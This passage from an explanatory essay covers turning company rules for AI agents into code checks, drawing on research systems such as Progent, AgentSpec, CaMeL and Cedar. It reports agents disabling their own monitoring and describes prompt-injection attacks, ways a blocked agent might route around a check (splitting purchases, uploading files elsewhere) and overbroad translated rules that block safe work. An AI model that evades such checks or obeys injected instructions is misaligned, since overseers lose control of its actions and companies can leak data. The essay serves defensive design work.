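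Agents have also weakened safeguards they could access, as ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) reports, so the check has to be somewhere the agent can't change it. A mail server normally meets that condition, unless the agent can read a file containing an administrator's password.

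## Which rules can be written as code?

A mail server can enforce the email rule because it only has to check the recipient's address. Other rules depend on what the agent did earlier, what a message means or why the agent is acting, and these are harder for a program to check.

| Example rules | What the check must know | Can code decide it? |
|---|---|---|
| Email only example.com; spend at most $100 on a purchase | One argument of one call | Exactly |
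| Spend at most $500 a day; send nothing outside after reading a secret | The calls made so far | Exactly, if the record is complete |
| Put nothing confidential in a message | What the text means | Approximately |
| Act only in the customer's interest | The purpose of the action and the alternatives | No |

"Exactly" means that the code always applies the condition as written, even if the company meant something else. The email check wrongly blocks a message to a colleague at a subsidiary with its own domain, and allows one to `project-team@example.com` even if that mailing list includes the outside lawyer. Better data, such as a full list of the company's domains and of mailing lists with outside members, fixes both errors.

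The limit on a single purchase has a different gap, because an agent can split a $180 order into two of $90. A limit on the daily total closes this gap if every purchase goes through the check and the total is updated before the next purchase starts. Otherwise, two agents could both read a total of $450, spend $50 each and bring the total to $550.

The rule about secrets specifies the order of events exactly, but the company cares about whether a message contains a secret. The rule would stop an agent that opened a salary file in the morning from confirming a meeting with an outside guest in the afternoon. Yet an agent that had never opened a file could send out a secret that an employee had pasted into the chat.

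A program can search free text for a known password or anything shaped like a card number, but it will probably miss a paraphrased secret such as "the offer is a bit under two million". A trained classifier is better at catching paraphrases, but it also flags harmless messages. If 10 of 10,000 messages are confidential, a classifier that catches 90% of those and wrongly flags 2% of the rest will stop nine leaks and block about 200 harmless messages.

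No field in a tool call records whether an action is in the customer's interest. A company can write a substitute rule, such as "book the cheapest hotel that meets the customer's requirements", which code can check if the requirements are precise. But the rule will block some good choices and allow some bad ones.

In *ActPlane*, Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026) sorted 1,361 rules that 64 popular software projects had written for coding agents by what they concerned. About 17% concerned only reasoning, communication or style, and 38% concerned the contents of files. Another 29% concerned a single event, such as pushing code to the main branch, and 16% concerned a relation between events, such as running the tests before committing.

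Therefore, 83% of the rules concerned things a program could observe. But only 26.4% of those rules, or about 22% of the total, named the exact commands, files or patterns to check. For example, a program can't check "Run the full test suite" until somebody specifies which command does that. Language models classified the rules, and people reviewed a sample of 100 statements. Rules for dealing with customers probably depend on judgement more often than rules for writing code.

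### Rules over tool arguments

A company can write the email rule once, but it cannot write a separate list of permitted recipients for every task. Shi, He and colleagues (2025), in *Progent*, have a language model do this. It reads the user's request and lists the calls that the task needs. For "email Anna the meeting notes", the list might be:

```
allow read_file   when path == "notes.docx"
allow send_email  when to == "anna@example.com"
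```

Progent blocks every other call. Since an agent learns more about its task as it works, the model can propose a new list. Let A(P) be the set of calls that list P allows. A solver, which is a program that settles logical formulas, tests whether

```
A(P_new) ⊆ A(P_old)
```

If a newly generated list adds no permissions, Progent adopts it. Otherwise the change needs approval. An attacker's text can still trigger a request for more permissions, but it cannot add them without approval. A company can also set fixed rules that the generated list cannot override.

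Shi and colleagues tested Progent on AgentDojo, a benchmark that hides malicious instructions in the emails, files and web pages an agent reads during everyday tasks. With every new permission approved automatically, the attack success rate fell from 39.9% to 1.0%, with little change in the share of tasks completed. When a careful person reviewed the permission lists, the rate fell to zero, and only 6% of updates needed approval. The researchers left out attacks that persuade an agent to choose one legitimate hotel over another, because the task permits the call that makes the booking.

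Yu, Kim and Choi (*NOMOS*, 2026) got less favourable results when they ran Progent on AgentDojo's banking tasks with a smaller open model. Attack success fell from 46.5% to 5.6%, but so did completion of ordinary tasks, from 79.2% to 62.5%. Of the 16 attacks that still succeeded, 12 came from two requests to pay a bill, one of them "pay the bill, like last month". Neither request named the account, so the generated list could not restrict the recipient. This explanation is convincing, although Yu and colleagues were testing a rival to their own system and used only 16 ordinary tasks.

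Wang, Poskitt and Sun (2025), in *AgentSpec*, let people write rules that consist of a trigger, one or more conditions and a response. The email rule might look like this:

```
rule @outside_email
trigger send_email
check !is_company_address
enforce user_inspection
end
```

Each condition in an AgentSpec rule is a function, so the rule can use facts that are not in the tool call, such as whether an object is fragile. But the function still has to get the answer right, and one of AgentSpec's example conditions, `contains_sensitive_info`, is as hard to decide as any other question about free text.

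In tests with a simulated household robot, AgentSpec stopped every hazardous task, and completion of safe tasks fell only from 58.62% to 54.26%. But the researchers had written the rules from descriptions of the risks in the test set, so the result is weak evidence of how AgentSpec would handle hazards that nobody has listed.

### Tracking where data came from

Some rules depend on where an argument came from. A company might require an agent to send a customer's file only to that customer. The address and the file can both look valid even when the file belongs to someone other than the recipient.

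CaMeL, a system that Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in 2025, makes such rules checkable. As *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) describes it, one model writes a plan from the user's request without reading any untrusted data. A second model, which has no tools, reads the untrusted data and extracts values from it. An interpreter then runs the plan, records where each value came from and applies the company's policies before each tool call:

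```
address from customer 4417,  file from customer 4417   →  allow
address from customer 4417,  file from customer 5102   →  deny
```

Tracking also improves on the crude rule about secrets. The agent that read the salary file can still confirm a meeting, as long as nothing in the message came from that file.

The checks on origin are essential to CaMeL's security. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) reports that when CaMeL was rerun with those checks switched off, 138 of 141 attacks in one category succeeded with one model. With the checks on, every attack failed, but the agents completed far fewer tasks. Yu and colleagues report that in CaMeL's own evaluation, the share of tasks completed fell by 3 to 32 percentage points, depending on the model.

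*SPA* (2026), which describes a similar system, helps explain the loss. Its origin checks blocked the last four successful attacks but cut task completion from 53.0% to 29.0%. They stopped about 53% of trials, usually because the agent tried to use data from an untrusted source as an argument. Legitimate tasks often require this, since an agent can't pay a bill without using the account number printed on it.

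Labels also spread. If a model reads ten documents and one is secret, anything it writes afterwards might contain the secret, so a cautious system labels all of it secret. *Sightline* (2026) estimates which inputs influenced a call and drops the other labels. It removed more unnecessary labels than most of the methods it was compared with, and no attack got through in its tests. However, the decision to block is then no more reliable than the estimate, even if the rule is exact. When a call is blocked, *APPA* (2026) instead guides the agent towards a permitted alternative. Under one of its two sets of prompts, agents completed 69% to 77% of tasks without a successful attack, compared with 36% to 45% under a version of FIDES, another tracking system.

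Better labels cannot help if the user has told the agent to trust the wrong document. Suppose an employee asks the agent to pay a bill using the details on it, and an attacker has changed the account number. The system correctly records that the number came from the bill, as the employee asked, so it allows the payment. *The LLMbda Calculus* finds the same kind of failure in four systems and calls it a "semantic limit" of the approach.

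### Policy languages

Companies with hundreds of rules need to keep them consistent, which is difficult if they are scattered through hook scripts. Cedar, from AWS, is a language built for writing permissions. The email rule might be:

```
permit (principal, action == Action::"send_email", resource)
when { ["example.com"].containsAll(context.recipient_domains) };
```

Cedar refuses any request that no rule permits, and a "forbid" rule overrides a "permit". Cedar has no more information than a hook does, so the harness still has to extract the domains from the addresses and, for a spending limit, supply the day's total.

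Cedar's advantage is that another program can analyse the rules before anyone uses them. Millstone and colleagues, whose gateway uses Cedar, explain that this analysis can find rules that conflict or have no effect, and policies that deny everything. It needs an accurate description of the data types involved, and it can't show whether the company chose the right rule. The released version of their gateway does not run the analysis. The gateway's low failure rate also doesn't measure Cedar alone, because the gateway removes and masks data as well.

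### Turning a written policy into checks

Most company policies are written in ordinary language, so somebody has to translate them into code. To measure what goes wrong when a language model does this, Yu and colleagues had a 26-billion-parameter model extract rules from the policies of a simulated airline and a simulated shop, then used ordinary code to look for rules that could not work.

Structural defects appeared in 37% of the 79 candidate rules produced from the airline policy and 13% of the 53 produced from the shop policy. One clause required the agent to authenticate the user before any action. The model turned it into a rule that blocked every tool until the user was authenticated, including the two tools the agent needed for authentication. Another rule required the user's confirmation for eight tools that only read data. A larger model also produced defective rules.

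After repairs and rejections, ten rules remained for the airline and five for the shop. Enforcing them reduced the share of data-changing calls that broke the policy from 66.3% to 2.6% for the airline and from 30.8% to 6.9% for the shop, without lowering task success. These figures cover only the clauses that the researchers encoded as a reference, so they leave out any that nobody could write as code. They also depend on how the policy is read. If a customer's single confirmation can cover a batch of changes, the airline's violation rate before enforcement is 36.8% instead of 66.3%. The person who writes the check has to choose one reading, while a model interpreting the policy can choose a different one each time.

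Other studies have found rules that run but mean the wrong thing. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) had a model translate an airline policy five times and ran each version in 15 simulations. Eight of the 75 runs failed, seven of them on the same task. The original policy gave several alternative grounds for cancelling a booking, and the translation made one of them compulsory:

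```
original:     A or B or C
translation:  A and (B or C)
```

The hand-written version passed every run. The same mistake in an email policy could require an agent to have both a manager's approval and no attachments, when either was supposed to be enough.

Translations may err towards refusing too much. *Prose2Policy (P2P)* (Gupta and Sreenivasamurthy, 2026) translated written access rules into Rego, the language of the widely used policy engine Open Policy Agent. Of the policies the system accepted, 95.3% compiled. The results passed 98.9% of the negative tests, which check that a policy refuses what it should, but only 82.2% of the positive tests, which check that it allows what it should. A high score on negative tests doesn't by itself show that a policy is correct, because a policy that refuses everything passes them all. The system also generated the tests, so a misreading of the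 original sentence could affect both the rule and its test.

In *AgentSpec*, some rules written by OpenAI's o1 model blocked safe actions and others missed unsafe ones. The model turned a warning about pouring liquids into a ban on all pouring, so the robot could not water a plant. Another of its rules did not flag heating a kettle full of wine as unsafe. Wang and colleagues report 95.56% precision and 70.96% recall for these rules, but they also describe 95.56% as the share of risky cases stopped, which would be the recall. Because these descriptions conflict, neither number is safe to rely on.

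Duties are harder to translate into code than prohibitions. *Extracting Next Generation Access Control Policies from Natural Language Using LLMs* (2026) notes that the software it used enforces "must" only as permission, so a rule that the agent must copy the legal team on every contract would merely allow it to do so. A hook can do better by refusing any contract email without the legal team's address. But if the agent must report an accidental disclosure within a day and never tries to, the hook has no tool call to check. The harness would need a timer or would have to send the report itself.

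### Tools that do not describe their output

Even a rule translated perfectly into code needs data that a program can read. In *Mitigating Taint-Style Vulnerabilities in MCP Servers via Security-Aware Tool Descriptions*, Shi, Fu and colleagues (2026) connected to 100 popular open-source MCP servers and collected the descriptions of their 1,856 tools. They searched GitHub for servers, ranked the results by stars, and left out those that create their tools while running.

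All 1,856 tools declared the structure of their input, but only 234, or about one in eight, declared the structure of their output. A hook can therefore usually find the field that holds an email's recipient, but a check that removes customers' phone numbers from a reply often has no declared field to look for. Tracking systems have the same difficulty. If a system can't separate the public and confidential data in a reply, it has to label the whole reply confidential.

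An operator can work out the format of a tool's output and write the description by hand, as Millstone and colleagues did for their gateway. This is manageable for a few important tools, but an update can change the format without warning. Checks can also be hard to write when a tool does declare its input. About 5% of the tools run terminal commands, and a single text field called `command` can be used to do almost anything.

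### The email rule with every layer in place

The company can now combine the mechanisms. The system prompt gives the rule, its purpose and the way to get an exception:

```
Email to addresses outside example.com needs the legal team's approval.
The aim is to keep client documents inside the company, so do not send
them out by other routes either.
```

The hook applies the part that code can decide exactly:

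```python
def before_send_email(call):
    outside = [a for a in call.to + call.cc + call.bcc
               if a.rsplit("@", 1)[-1].lower() != "example.com"]
    if not outside or approvals.use_once(call):
        return allow()
    ask_legal_team(call)
    return deny("Email outside example.com needs the legal team's approval. "
                "They have your request. Do not send this another way.")
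```

When an employee asks the agent to send the contract to the lawyer, the agent should explain that this needs approval. If it tries to send the email anyway, the hook stops it. The legal team can then approve the email, and the agent can send it. The approval has to cover the exact recipients, text and attachments, or the agent could get permission for a short note and then attach the contract.

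The hook still works after an attacker has persuaded the model to ignore the rule or a summary has dropped it. When the hook blocks an action, the denial message also reminds the agent of the rule. But uploading the contract to a file-sharing site never triggers this hook, so only the prompt can discourage the agent from doing that. The legal team may also know that the company hired this lawyer last week, but that fact may not be in any system the agent or the hook can read.

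Nobody appears to have tested all four together, but there is some evidence that a resistant model and a check work better together than either does alone. Without a defence, 6.8% of the AgentDojo attacks on Claude Sonnet 4 succeeded, compared with 0.5% with Progent. With Progent, 1.0% of the attacks on GPT-4o succeeded.

The layers can also contradict each other. The longer system prompt suggested earlier allowed the agent to confirm a meeting with an outside guest if it attached nothing, but this hook would block that email. The agent might then conclude that the email tool was broken and try to send the message another way. The company has to either remove the exception from the prompt, as the version above does, or add it to the hook, which can check whether anything is attached but not whether the email confirms a meeting.

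A badly worded denial can undermine the prompt too. Progent's default message gives the reason for the refusal and then adds, "Please try other tools or arguments and continue to finish the user task". That is sensible advice if the agent has chosen the wrong file, but if the agent was blocked from emailing the contract to the lawyer, it could encourage the agent to upload the contract somewhere instead.

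Approvals cause trouble when they are in the wrong place or too broad. If a manager approves an email in the chat, the model reads the approval but the hook does not, so the email stays blocked. If the legal team gets tired of requests and permanently approves all mail to the law firm, the hook will let the next contract through too, even if an attacker requested it.

The prompt and the hook can also end up enforcing different rules when the operator updates only one of them. Suppose the company buys another firm and allows email to its domain. If the operator updates only the prompt, the hook blocks legitimate messages and logs the refusals. If the operator updates only the hook, the agent may keep declining to write to the new colleagues, and the hook logs nothing because the agent never proposes an email. The operator can catch either mismatch by running a set of sample requests, some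 allowed and some forbidden, through the whole agent whenever either version of the rule changes.
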